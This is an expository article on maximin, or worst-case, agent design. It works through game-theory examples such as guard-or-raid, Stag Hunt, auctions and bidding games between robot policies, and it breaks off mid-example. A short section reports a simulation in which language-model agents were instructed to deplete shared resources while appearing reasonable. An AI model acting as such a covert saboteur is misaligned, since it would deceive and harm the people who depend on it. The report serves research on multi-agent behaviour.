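# What happens when agents designed for the worst case meet each other

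## Designing an agent for the worst case, and why the worst case may not come

In worst-case design, the designer chooses an agent's strategy as if all the other agents wanted to minimise its payoff. Engineers design controllers, network protocols, bidding programs and robots this way, usually because they can't control the other agents and know little about their purposes. The chosen strategy guarantees the agent a minimum payoff whatever the others do.

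When many designers use this method, each agent is prepared for an attack that quite possibly none of the others will make. No designer has worked out what the agents will do to one another instead, or what each will gain, because every designer was planning for that attack.

### Games and guarantees

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that turns every combination of strategies into a payoff for each player. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player might face. Players may also randomise among their strategies, in which case "payoff" means expected payoff.

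A zero-sum game has two players whose payoffs add up to zero, so if one receives *f*, the other receives −*f* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023, *Games on Graphs*). Few real encounters are like this, but computer scientists still use zero-sum games. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) explains why with the example of a hydroelectric dam. A controller that learns from data can at best be right statistically, which is not good enough for a dam that must never cause a flood, whatever the weather does. The designer therefore models the weather and the electricity grid's requests as a single opponent whose goal is a flood.

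Designers can treat even an indifferent environment, such as the weather, as malicious, because a strategy that beats a malicious environment also copes with an indifferent one. In *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*, Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015) call the fully hostile environment a "bold abstraction" of reality and say it is popular because it is "simple and sound" in this sense. They add that the resulting strategies can be overcautious, and that the method sometimes finds no winning strategy where one exists once the designer takes the environment's real goal into account.

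The promise has an exact form. For each of a player's strategies, find the lowest payoff that the others could inflict on it. The highest of these lows is the player's security level:

*v* = max over *s* of ( min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) )

Here *s* ranges over the player's own strategies, *t* over everything the others might do, and *u* is the player's payoff. A maximin strategy is any *s* that guarantees *v*.

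Only the player's own payoff appears in the formula. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a maximin player needs to know nothing about what the opponent wants, so a designer who lacks that information can still use the method. Calculating *v* means solving a zero-sum game in which the opponent's payoff is −*u*, which linear programming does efficiently for a finite two-player game. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that the floor is tight when players may randomise, meaning that an opponent bent on harm has a strategy that holds the player to *v*, however the player responds.

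Economists more often start from Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Equilibrium is good for describing where well-informed players might settle, but it doesn't limit an agent's losses when others deviate. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2011) gives the example of an agent that picks routes for messages through a network. If it plays its part of an equilibrium but other agents crash or don't play theirs, the outcome can be quite poor. Tennenholtz therefore argues for designing by security level, especially where that level is close to the equilibrium payoff. Another reason to do so is that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a mixed-strategy equilibrium, even with two players.

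We can also compare strategies without assuming a particular opponent. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the others might do, and better against something. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Admissibility matters most when a player can't avoid losing in the worst case. Brenguier and colleagues give a small example in which a player can reach her goal only if the opponent lets her through. A hostile opponent would refuse forever, so her security level is a loss. The maximin standard therefore rates all her strategies equally, even walking into a dead end. But approaching the opponent dominates walking into the dead end, because it succeeds against some opponents and the dead end always fails, so the dead end is not admissible.

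### Games on graphs

A dam controller makes decisions over decades, and the weather changes between them. Computer scientists describe such processes with a game graph, on which the players move a single token from vertex to vertex along the edges. In the simplest version, each vertex belongs to one player, who decides where the token goes next. In a bidding game, the players bid before every move, and the winner decides. The token's path, which may be infinite, is called a play and determines each player's payoff.

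A strategy on a game graph is a rule that takes the history of the token so far and returns the next move. Bertrand and colleagues note that a starting vertex and a strategy for each player determine exactly one infinite play. Two finished agents that do not randomise therefore have only one possible future together, called their joint play, although it can be hard to work out.

A reachability goal requires the token to arrive at some vertex in a target set, while a safety goal requires it to stay within a safe set forever. Against an enemy, both can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the game, as *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) recalls. The dam controller's safety goal is never to reach the vertex that Brice labels "Flood". To be sure of that, it must also avoid the vertex "High", because if rain comes while the water is high, no move will prevent the flood. Its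 winning strategy is therefore to release water early, even though a drought may be coming and the release may turn out to be a waste.

When one player wants the token to reach a target (a reachability goal) and the other wants to keep it out (a safety goal), one wins exactly when the other loses. If both players have the same kind of goal, the game is no longer zero-sum. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) covers the case of two reachability goals, where neither player wins if the play goes on forever without reaching either target. With two safety goals, an endless play that avoids both danger zones is a win for both. Yet if both players' designers work from the worst case, each will wrongly model the other player as trying to steer the token into the danger zone.

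Some goals are a matter of degree. In a mean-payoff game every step carries a reward *w*, and the player wants a high long-run average:

mean payoff = lim inf, as *n* → ∞, of (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

The definition uses the lower limit because, as Brenguier and colleagues remark, the running average may rise and fall forever without settling. Rewards from any finite number of early steps don't affect the mean payoff, so a path that collects nothing for a million steps and then alternates between rewards of 2 and 0 has a mean payoff of 1. The infinite horizon spares the designer from saying in advance how many requests the machine will serve, even though any real machine will eventually stop running.

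### From the imagined enemy to the real opponent

With these terms the argument about worst-case design takes five steps.

1. Each designer knows the goal of their own agent and nothing reliable about anyone else's.
2. So each designer sets up a private zero-sum game. It keeps the real rules and the agent's real payoff, and it replaces the other player with an enemy who wants that payoff to be as low as possible. Two designers thus solve two different games, and in general neither is the game that their agents will play.
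3. The solution is a maximin strategy, together with a floor *v* that the strategy guarantees.
4. The agents meet. The guarantee covers every strategy an opponent could use, so it covers the strategy of another cautious agent, and each agent receives at least its floor.
5. Nothing forces the payoff down to the floor. It lands exactly there only if the other agent's way of protecting itself happens to be as damaging as anything else it could have done, and no designer was aiming at that.

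The floor is therefore a guarantee, not a prediction. Almagor, Avni and Ewaied (2026) observe in *Analyzing the Interaction of Optimal Strategies in Mean-Payoff Bidding Games* that "when all players play defensively, no player actually attacks." They write that the guarantees "might be overly pessimistic" when the other agents are not pure adversaries, and they compute what the agents actually receive in one family of auction games.

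The fourth step is safe provided that the designer's model includes every move the real opponent can make. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove it for one-shot games in a couple of lines, since what holds against all strategies holds against any one of them. The fifth step is a weaker claim than it may seem. In a zero-sum game the opponent really is an enemy, and two maximin players get exactly their floors. The same can happen in other games, because some maximin strategies yield the same payoff whatever the opponent does. Hargreaves Heap and Seven reproduce a game of this kind, which John Harsanyi discussed in 1964. Caution can also lead an agent to attack, because in some games the safest move is to strike first.

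If every agent is designed for the worst case, there is a good case for forecasting that they will all play their maximin strategies. Almagor and colleagues prefer this forecast to Nash equilibrium because an equilibrium requires each agent to know what its competitors want and to trust them to pursue it. Nash equilibrium also leaves open how the agents reached it. Either they adjusted to one another over time, which does not always lead to an equilibrium, or a central authority assigned their strategies. Designers working separately can choose maximin strategies without this knowledge, trust or coordination. The forecast's main weakness is its assumption that every agent is designed this way. A single agent with a different design changes the joint play, though it cannot push the others below the payoff their maximin strategies guarantee.

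### Guard or raid

Suppose two neighbours each keep a store of goods, and each can spend one night guarding their own store or raiding the other's. They choose at the same time. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other guards | Other raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Raid** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The row player's designer wants the highest guaranteed payoff. Guarding pays 3 against a guard and 2 against a raider, so it guarantees 2. Raiding pays 4 against a guard and 0 against a raider, so it guarantees only 0. Mixing the two does not raise the guarantee above 2. If the player guards with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − *p* against a guard and 2*p* against a raider. Since *p* is at most 1, the lower figure is always 2*p*, which is highest at *p* = 1. Guarding is therefore the only maximin strategy, and the security level is 2.

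In the zero-sum game that the designer solved, the enemy always raids, because raiding lowers the row player's payoff whether the row player guards (from 3 to 2) or raids (from 4 to 0). But the real neighbour's designer did the same calculation and also chose to guard. Both players therefore guard, and each gets 3, which is 50% more than the guaranteed 2.

This pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who knew the other would guard would raid and get 4 instead of 3. The game has three equilibria. In two, one player raids and gets 4 while the other guards and gets 2. In the third, both players randomise. If the other player guards with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* from guarding and 4*q* from raiding. These are equal at *q* = 2/3, which gives each player an expected payoff of 8/3.

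So two guards who know nothing about each other get 3 each, while players in the mixed equilibrium average 8/3 because one time in nine they both raid and get nothing. In each of the other two equilibria, the raider gets 4, which is more than either guard gets. Guard-or-raid is a Hawk-Dove game, in which aggression benefits a player facing a peaceful opponent but harms both players if both are aggressive. Hargreaves Heap and Seven report the same ranking for Hawk-Dove. They also prove that in a game with two players and two actions each, a pair of maximin players can't both do better than they would in every equilibrium.

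Equilibrium strategies carry a risk here that guarding does not. If each neighbour plays the equilibrium in which they are the raider, both raid and both get 0, well under the security level. The mixed equilibrium strategy can also fall short, since it earns only 4/3 against a player who always raids. A maximin strategy guarantees the security level whatever the other player does. Domination doesn't help choose between raiding and guarding in this game. Both are admissible, because raiding is better against a guard and guarding is better against a raider.

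Each guard gets the extra unit only as long as neither neighbour knows how the other's agent works. If one neighbour finds out, the best reply is to raid, and the guard's payoff drops to 2. The designer's figure is therefore too low when two guards meet, but exactly right when a guard meets a selfish opponent who knows how it works.

Mistaking a strategy's guaranteed payoff for its expected payoff can even reverse a comparison between strategies. Tennenholtz constructed a two-by-two game in which the row player's maximin strategy guarantees 50, while the only equilibrium pays that player 52. But the maximin strategy pays 60 if the column player chooses the first column and 50 if the second, and a column player who also plays maximin chooses the first column with probability 6/11. The row player then expects 60 × 6/11 + 50 × 5/11, or about 55.5, which is about 3.5 more than in equilibrium.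 The column player expects 150 either way. Tennenholtz's comparison of 50 with 52 is still correct as a statement about guarantees.

### Agents with orders to attack

An agent that expects adversaries differs from one instructed to be an adversary. In one simulated institution, ten language-model agents jointly decided over thirty rounds how to invest shared resources, and the experimenters instructed some of them to deplete the resources while appearing reasonable. These saboteurs drifted towards cooperating despite their instructions, and the institution broke down only when they made up a very large share of the group.

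Here, as with the two guards who leave each other's stores alone, an expected attack doesn't happen, but the causes are unrelated. The saboteurs had harm as their goal and failed to stick to it, which the experimenters attribute to their own difficulty in getting such behaviour out of the models and hope to correct. The guards never had that goal, and they leave each other alone by doing exactly what their designers chose.

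## Two cautious players in a one-shot game

In a one-shot game, each player chooses once without seeing the other's choice, so nobody can learn, retaliate or build a reputation. It is therefore the simplest setting for testing whether two maximin players do better or worse than two players who follow a Nash equilibrium. In the guard-or-raid game, the answer depended on the equilibrium. Two guards did better than the players in the mixed equilibrium, but a lone raider did better than either guard.

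Hargreaves Heap and Seven started from evidence that many people in rich countries see the world as zero-sum. Someone with that outlook might use maximin everywhere, even where both sides could gain. Economists since Adam Smith have mostly assumed that such people harm themselves, and in the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition eliminates firms that don't behave like profit maximisers. Hargreaves Heap and Seven looked for games in which the cautious players do better.

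### Doing better than equilibrium

Their first example has three actions for each player.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose x with probability 1/2 and y and z with probability 1/4 each, and each has an expected payoff of 5.75. The only maximin strategy is to choose y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. It earns 5.5 against x, 6.5 against y and 5.5 against z, so it guarantees 5.5. The equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2.5, which is what it earns against z.

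Two maximin players each get an expected payoff of 6.125. In the zero-sum game the designer imagines, the opponent mixes x and z equally and never plays y, because y gives the maximin player an extra unit. But a real cautious opponent plays y with probability 5/8, because y is a large part of its own maximin strategy, so the expected payoff is 6.5 × 5/8 + 5.5 × 3/8 = 6.125.

Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, presented this game to an online forum of decision theorists. The economist Karl Schlag replied that something must be missing, because a maximin payoff can't be strictly larger than an equilibrium payoff. He was right about the payoff that maximin guarantees. At an equilibrium each player is using a best reply, which earns at least what the maximin strategy would earn against the same opponent, and therefore at least the guarantee. In this game the guarantee is 5.5 and the equilibrium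 payoff is 5.75. But as Seven answered, two maximin players actually receive 6.125, and the limit doesn't apply to that payoff.

Maximin also does well against equilibrium play. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player earns 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. A lone maximin player in a population of equilibrium players therefore earns as much as the others, and it earns more when it meets another maximin player. This comparison includes only two types, however. A third type that always played y would earn 7.625 against a maximin player, while maximin players earn 6.125 from one another, so the third type could spread among them. The maximin player would also benefit from meeting the third type, earning 6.5 instead of 6.125.

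In another of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's examples, each player ranks the nine outcomes from 1 (least liked) to 9 (favourite). Averaging ranks makes no sense, so the players don't randomise.

| | z | y | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z** | 6, 6 | 4, 3 | 8, 7 |
| **y** | 3, 4 | 5, 5 | 9, 2 |
| **x** | 7, 8 | 2, 9 | 1, 1 |

A maximin player chooses z, because its worst outcome is 4, compared with 3 for y and 1 for x. When two maximin players meet, each gets 6. The only equilibrium is for both to play y, which gives each of them 5. Neither gains by switching alone, because against y, x gives 2 and z gives 4.

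If one player finds out that the other will play z, the best reply is x, which gives 7 instead of 6. In guard-or-raid, the guard lost a unit when the other player made this kind of discovery, but here the cautious player moves up from 6 to 8. Hargreaves Heap and Seven count this as a win for maximin over a best responder, 8 against 7. But these numbers are ranks, so comparing them across players doesn't show who gained more. A safer conclusion is that the cautious player lost nothing by being predictable. The same player does badly against someone who plays the equilibrium action y, getting only the floor of 4.

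### Why it takes a third action

Two maximin players with only two actions each can't both beat every equilibrium. The proof is short and explains a lot about guard-or-raid.

Every equilibrium gives each player at least their security level, so two maximin players can do better than every equilibrium only if both get more than their security levels. Against a player's maximin strategy, the opponent would then have a harsh action, which holds the player to the security level, and a kind action, which gives the player more. Each player would have to use the kind action at least some of the time, or the other would get only their security level.

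Kind must be at least as good a reply to harsh as harsh is. If harsh were better, a player could move a little probability from kind to harsh and earn more against the opponent's harsh action. Since that action determines the player's worst-case payoff, the worst-case payoff would rise, and the original strategy would not have been maximin.

If both players are kind and neither wants to switch, that outcome is an equilibrium, and it gives each of them at least as much as two maximin players get. If one of them would rather be harsh when the other is kind, then harsh against kind is an equilibrium, because kind is a best reply to harsh. The harsh player gets at least as much there as from mutual maximin. Guard-or-raid is an example of the second case, because guarding is the kind action and a lone raider gets 4, while two guards get 3 each.

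A third action for just one player is enough to break the argument, as a small game in Hargreaves Heap and Seven demonstrates.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

The column player never does better with M than with L. Its maximin strategy is always to play L, and the only equilibrium, which pays 3/2 to the row player and 2 to the column player, doesn't use M either. But the row player's designer still has to allow for M. If the row player chooses T with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 1 − *p* against M and 2*p* against R. These are equal at *p* = 1/3, which guarantees the row player 2/3, the most it can guarantee. The row player therefore chooses B with probability 2/3, and against L both players get an expected payoff of 7/3.

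Without M, the row player's maximin strategy is to play T three times in four, and both players get only 3/2. Neither player uses M, but its presence makes both better off solely because the row player prepares for it.

### Same incentives, different results

Hargreaves Heap and Seven test how general these examples are by adding a bonus to one player's payoff that depends only on what the opponent does. The player can't influence the bonus, so for any given move by the opponent, the player's own actions compare just as they did before, and the equilibria stay the same. The worst cases do change, and the maximin strategies may change with them.

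We can change the first 3×3 game by subtracting 4 from each player's payoff whenever the opponent plays x and adding 3 whenever the opponent plays y or z. Against x, a player's three actions now give 3, 0 or 4. Action z gives the 4, and it gives more than 4 against y and z, so it is the only maximin strategy and guarantees 4. Two maximin players get 6 each, compared with 5.25 in equilibrium.

If each player now gets 1 more when the opponent plays y and 1 less when the opponent plays z, the equilibrium payoff is still 5.25, because the opponent plays y and z equally often in equilibrium. Action z is still the only maximin strategy and still guarantees 4. But two maximin players now get 5 each, less than in equilibrium. The two games have the same equilibria, maximin strategies and guarantees, but they differ in how well a player does when the opponent plays its maximin strategy.

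The general theorems follow the same logic. For any equilibrium of any finite two-player game, some set of bonuses leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged and makes each player's security level equal to that player's equilibrium payoff. Two maximin players then do at least as well as in that equilibrium. To do strictly better, each maximin strategy must be a best reply to some mixture of the opposing actions that carry no bonus, because those actions determine the security level. The opponent's maximin strategy must also yield a larger average bonus than its equilibrium strategy does. In the first 3×3 game, the bonus is on y. A maximin player earns 5.5 against x or z and 6.5 against y, and a maximin opponent plays y with probability 5/8, compared with 1/4 for an equilibrium opponent.

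To beat every equilibrium at once, the bonus comparison must hold for each one. Suitable bonuses always exist when no equilibrium strategy is pure, both players have at least two actions, and one of them has at least three.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that the ranking does not generally depend on exact payoffs. Think of a game as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs. Apart from a set of points with no volume, every game in which mutual maximin strictly beats all equilibria lies in a small region of games with the same property. Such regions exist for every size of game from 2×3 upwards, and regions in which equilibrium beats mutual maximin exist from 2×2 upwards.

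Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric 3×3 games in which each player ranks the nine outcomes without ties. A third of these have exactly one pure equilibrium. In those games, two maximin players reach the equilibrium 72.72% of the time, both do strictly better than it in only 3.86% of cases, and both do strictly worse in 23.42%. So when the two rules lead to different outcomes, both players do better at the equilibrium about six times out of seven. The paper's conclusion that neither rule is always better is correct but somewhat understates equilibrium's advantage. However, these counts don't show which games designers actually face.

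A model of two competing firms, also from Hargreaves Heap and Seven, shows more clearly what the outcome depends on. The price is 24 minus total output, each unit costs 12 to make, and each firm can make at most *K* units. A firm that makes *q* units while its rival makes *r* earns *q*(12 − *q* − *r*). If *K* is at least 4, each firm makes 4 units in equilibrium and earns 16.

A maximin firm prepares for a rival that runs at its full capacity, *K*, and so makes (12 − *K*)/2 units. If *K* is 6, each firm makes 3 units, the price stays high, and both earn 18. If *K* is 10, each makes 1 unit and earns 10. If *K* is 12, both shut down and earn nothing. Neither firm uses its full capacity, yet the extra capacity lowers both firms' profits. Some restraint benefits both firms, much as it would in a cartel, but how much each holds back depends on its rival's capacity and may be far from the most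 profitable amount.

### Unprofitable games

In some games, an equilibrium gives each player exactly their security level. Game theorists call these games unprofitable and have argued about them since the 1960s, because a player seems to gain nothing by taking the risks of equilibrium play. The game John Harsanyi discussed in 1964 is one example.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
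| **y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

If the row player chooses x with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* against x and 2(1 − *p*) against y. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, which gives a security level of 3/2. The column player's maximin strategy is to choose x with probability 2/5, which guarantees 8/5.

The equilibrium uses quite different probabilities. The row player chooses x with probability 4/5, which makes the column player indifferent, with 8/5 from either action. The column player chooses x with probability 1/2, which gives the row player 3/2 from either action. The equilibrium payoffs are 3/2 and 8/5, the same as the guarantees. Two maximin players also get 3/2 and 8/5, because each maximin strategy here earns the same amount whatever the other player does. The row player's equilibrium strategy is riskier, since it earns only 2/5 if the column player plays y.

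As Hargreaves Heap and Seven recount, Harsanyi argued in 1966 that rational players should choose maximin in such games. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler leaned toward the same view in 1972, and in 1985 Aumann wrote that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". In Harsanyi's game, the row player gets 3/2 from any strategy if the column player follows the equilibrium, so switching to maximin does not lower their payoff. Maximin still gives them 3/2 if the column player does something else.

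Two maximin players are not in equilibrium. A column player who expects the row player to choose x a quarter of the time can play x and get 1 × 1/4 + 4 × 3/4 = 3.25, about twice the guaranteed 8/5. So if Harsanyi's advice is right, and the column player knows that the row player follows it, the column player has a good reason to ignore it. The row player still gets 3/2, so neither player is worse off. But maximin can't be the rational choice for both players if each can predict the other. It makes more sense for players who can't, such as designers who work separately.

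Unprofitable games are more ordinary than they may sound. Tennenholtz considered two-by-two games in which no action is dominated and a player's two actions never pay that player the same against a given opposing action, and proved that if a player's maximin strategy is mixed, that player's security level equals their payoff in the mixed equilibrium. With payoffs *a* and *b* in the player's first row and *c* and *d* in the second, both equal (*ad* − *bc*)/(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*). For the row player in Harsanyi's game this is 6/4. The result doesn't cover guard-or-raid, where the maximin strategy is pure and guarantees less than the two players' average payoff in any equilibrium.

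Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested whether people play maximin in these games. Subjects played two games with three actions per player, and the equilibrium strategy was riskier in one than in the other. Neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game, and how well each predicted choices relative to the other depended on the risk. The results support the sceptics' doubts about equilibrium play in these games, but not their expectation that people would play maximin instead. Play did not settle on either strategy as subjects gained experience during the experiment.

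In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, an experiment with two actions per player, subjects' play differed greatly from both predictions even though they could choose the probabilities themselves. Difficulty randomising in the right proportions is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Quantal response equilibrium predicted their average choices well. In that model, people make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they take account of the mistakes of others.

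Theoretical results give reason to doubt that learning would help. *Learning in unprofitable games* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 2025) studies a class of three-by-three games under several processes of evolution and learning. Neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure maximin strategy is stable, and under some conditions play circles around the mixed equilibrium. All this makes maximin a less reliable forecast of how people, or agents that adjust as they go, will play. It matters much less for agents whose designers computed a maximin strategy in advance and fixed it.

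### What a guarantee costs

Tennenholtz's competitive safety analysis uses a ratio to measure how much a designer loses by giving up on equilibrium. A strategy is *C*-competitive if, in the limit as the number of players grows, the player's lowest equilibrium payoff is at most *C* times the payoff the strategy guarantees. If *C* is 1, the guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the lowest equilibrium payoff in that limit.

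The main application is a network with a fast line and a slow line. Suppose 900 agents each send one message. Those who choose the fast line split 1,800 units of value equally, and those who choose the slow line split 900. In equilibrium, 600 agents use the fast line and 300 use the slow one, and each agent gets 3 units.

Tennenholtz's safe strategy picks the fast line with probability 1/3 and the slow line with probability 2/3. Its worst case is an even split of the other agents, with about 450 on each line. The fast line then gives a payoff of 4 and the slow line 2, so the expected payoff is 4 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 8/3. The equilibrium payoff is 3, so the agent can secure eight-ninths of it without assuming anything about the other 899 agents. Tennenholtz proved that the ratio of the equilibrium payoff to the guaranteed one is at most 9/8 whenever the slow line is at least half as fast as the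 fast one.

An agent can do better by picking the fast line with probability 2/3. It then expects about 1,200/*F* + 300/*S* when *F* agents use the fast line and *S* use the slow one. With *F* + *S* = 900, this is lowest at *F* = 600 and *S* = 300, where it equals 3. In a large network of this kind, an agent loses almost nothing by playing safe.

If all 900 agents are cautious and use the same strategy, it hardly matters which of the two it is. The lines yield 2,700 in total as long as both are in use, so identical agents average 3 each. Agents that use Tennenholtz's strategy would therefore get the equilibrium payoff on average, although the strategy guarantees them only 8/3.

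Guarantees are worse in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If two bidders have private, independent valuations of the item, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and never bid above them, the worst case for a bidder with valuation *v* is a rival who bids their entire valuation. A bid of *b* then wins with probability *b*, for a gain of *v* − *b*, so the safest bid is *v*/2, which guarantees an expected gain of *v*²/4.

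But *v*/2 is also the equilibrium bid, so two cautious bidders end up in equilibrium, and each expects *v*²/2, twice the guarantee. Tennenholtz found that the ratio of the equilibrium payoff to the guarantee approaches *e*, about 2.7, as the number of bidders grows. Bidders therefore lose nothing by being cautious when the others are cautious too, though a designer who looked only at the guarantee would expect a large loss.

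### When the safest move is to strike first

In the games so far, caution has at worst reduced the players' profits, but it can also make them attack each other. An example is a variant of guard-or-raid with the same two neighbours, in which a neighbour who guards can't stop a raid and loses everything to it, and the plunder is worth less than before.

| | Other guards | Other raids |
|---|---|---|
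| **Guard** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Raid** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Guarding now guarantees a payoff of 0, and raiding guarantees 1. Mixing doesn't help, because a player who guards with probability *p* gets only 1 − *p* against a raider. Raiding is therefore the only maximin strategy, so both neighbours raid and each gets 1.

Mutual guarding would have paid 3, and it is an equilibrium because a player who is sure that the other will guard wants to guard too. Mutual raiding is also an equilibrium, and a third, in which each player guards with probability one half, pays 1.5 on average. Two maximin players end up in mutual raiding, the worst of the three. Each agent receives 1, the payoff its designer forecast against a hostile opponent, so the designers could not tell from the result that the other agent was only being careful.

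Cautious players choose whichever action pays more against a raid, the worst case in both games, so the temptation to raid a guarding neighbour doesn't affect their choice. In the original game, guarding against a raid pays 2 and raiding pays 0, so they guard, even though raiding a guarding neighbour would pay 4 instead of 3. In the new game, guarding against a raid pays 0 and raiding pays 1, so they raid, even though guarding would pay more if the neighbour guarded too.

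Two cautious players will leave each other in peace only if the best protection against an attack is something other than attacking. For both to get more than their guaranteed minimum as well, each player's protective strategy must leave the other better off than an enemy would. A worst-case designer doesn't check either condition, and can't check the second without knowing how the other agent protects itself.

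Adding 1 to every payoff in this game gives the version of the Stag Hunt that Hargreaves Heap and Seven include among the classic two-by-two games. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, so cautious hunters all go after hares.

In international politics, the same trap is called the security dilemma. States that want only to be safe take precautions that make their neighbours less safe, and the neighbours respond in kind. Robert Jervis analysed the problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), partly using the Stag Hunt. He argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The world is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and all preparations look alike, and safest when defence has the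 advantage and looks different from attack.

The advantage of defence corresponds roughly to how much better guarding does than raiding against a raid. The agent's choice depends on the designer's estimate of this advantage, which may be wrong. Jervis pointed to 1914, when European leaders believed that attack had the advantage and prepared to move first, shortly before trench warfare showed how strong defence was. A similar error in a designer's payoff table could make an agent raid when it would otherwise have guarded.

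Being able to tell defence from offence helps an agent that has time to act on what it sees. Suppose the neighbours can watch each other prepare and can still change their plans. A watchful agent guards as long as the other guards, and raids if the other prepares to raid. It earns 3 against a guard and 1 against a raider. An agent that always raids is also guaranteed 1, so the two strategies are equal by the maximin standard. But always raiding earns only 2 against a guard and does no better against a raider, so the watchful strategy dominates it. Two watchful agents leave each other alone and get 3 each. A designer who requires a maximin strategy to be admissible as well would therefore escape the trap here.

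Agents that can't watch each other need some trust, though perhaps not very much. *Safe Equilibrium*, a paper from a workshop on multi-agent security, proposes a compromise between equilibrium and maximin. The opponent behaves rationally with a specified probability *r* and may do anything otherwise, so worst-case design is the special case in which *r* is 0. If the rational opponent guards in the strike-first game, guarding earns at least 3*r* and raiding earns at least 2*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + *r*, so guarding is better when *r* exceeds 1/2.

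In conflicts that offer more choices than guarding and raiding, caution can lead players to arm less. In a model that Hargreaves Heap and Seven adapt from the economics of conflict, two players each divide resources *R* between arms and production, then split everything produced in proportion to their arms. Equilibrium players spend half their resources on arms, and each ends up with 0.5*R*. A maximin player prepares for an opponent who spends everything on arms. Against that opponent, a player who spends *g* on arms keeps a share *g*/(*g* + *R*) of its own output *R* − *g*. The amount kept is highest at *g* = (√2 − 1)*R*, or about 0.41*R*. Two cautious players therefore arm less than equilibrium players do, and each gets about 0.59*R*. They arm less because the opponent they prepare for produces nothing to seize, so arms can only protect their own output, which shrinks as they spend more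 on arms.

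## Two policies that bid for control of one robot

Two cautious players can also be two programs that control the same machine, such as a robot that has to reach two places. In *Auction-Based Scheduling*, Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2023) build a separate program, or policy, for each goal. Different teams can work on the two policies at the same time, and if one goal changes, the other policy can stay as it is. A single program for both goals would have to be redone whenever either goal changed.

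But the robot makes only one move at a time, and the policies may choose different moves, so they bid for each one. The designer of each policy assumes that the other policy is hostile, although it only has a different goal.

### Budgets and bids

The robot's position is a token on a game graph. The two policies start with budgets that add up to 1 and are useful only for bidding. At each vertex, both policies bid at the same time, and neither can bid more than it has. The higher bidder chooses the next vertex and pays its bid to the other policy. The total therefore stays at 1, and a policy that loses an auction has more to spend in the next one.

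David Richman suggested games with these rules in the late 1980s, and *Richman games* (Lazarus, Loeb and colleagues, 1996) worked out their theory. If a policy's goal is to reach a target, every vertex *v* has a threshold budget *T*(*v*). With more than this share of the money, the policy can reach the target whatever the opponent does. With less, an opponent can keep it away forever. The threshold is 0 at a target, where the policy has already succeeded, and 1 at a dead end outside the target, where no amount of money helps. Everywhere else it follows an averaging rule:

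*T*(*v*) = ½ ( *T*(*v*⁻) + *T*(*v*⁺) )

Here *v*⁻ is the next vertex with the lowest threshold and *v*⁺ the one with the highest.

To see why this works, suppose the policy has slightly more than the threshold, *T*(*v*) + ε. It bids half the gap between the two neighbours, ½(*T*(*v*⁺) − *T*(*v*⁻)), and plans to move to *v*⁻. If it wins, it pays the bid and has *T*(*v*⁻) + ε left. If it loses, it receives at least as much as it bid, leaving it with at least *T*(*v*⁺) + ε, which is enough wherever the opponent moves the token. Either way, the policy stays above the threshold. On a graph without cycles, the token must eventually reach a dead end. That dead end must be in the target, because at any other the policy would have more than 1, the total amount of money. On a graph with cycles, the policy must also bid so that the token leaves them.

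*Generalized Bidding Games* (Asadi, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a general equivalence between bidding games and games of chance, which also gives thresholds a meaning that doesn't involve money. In the simplest case, when every vertex has two possible next vertices, the threshold is the probability of missing the target if a fair coin chose every move.

### Both goals on one path

In the first example from Avni and colleagues, the robot starts at *a* and can go to *b* or *e*. From *b* it can go to *c* or *d*, and from *e* to *f* or *g*. It stops when it reaches any of those last four. The blue policy has to reach *c*, *d* or *g*, and the red policy has to reach *d* or *f*. We can find the thresholds by working backwards from the four endings.

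| Vertex | Blue's threshold | Red's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | 0 | 1 |
| *d* | 0 | 0 |
| *f* | 1 | 0 |
| *g* | 0 | 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 1/2 |
| *e* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *a* | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The coin leads to the same answer. It would make all four endings equally likely, so blue, which accepts three of them, would fail a quarter of the time, and red would fail half the time.

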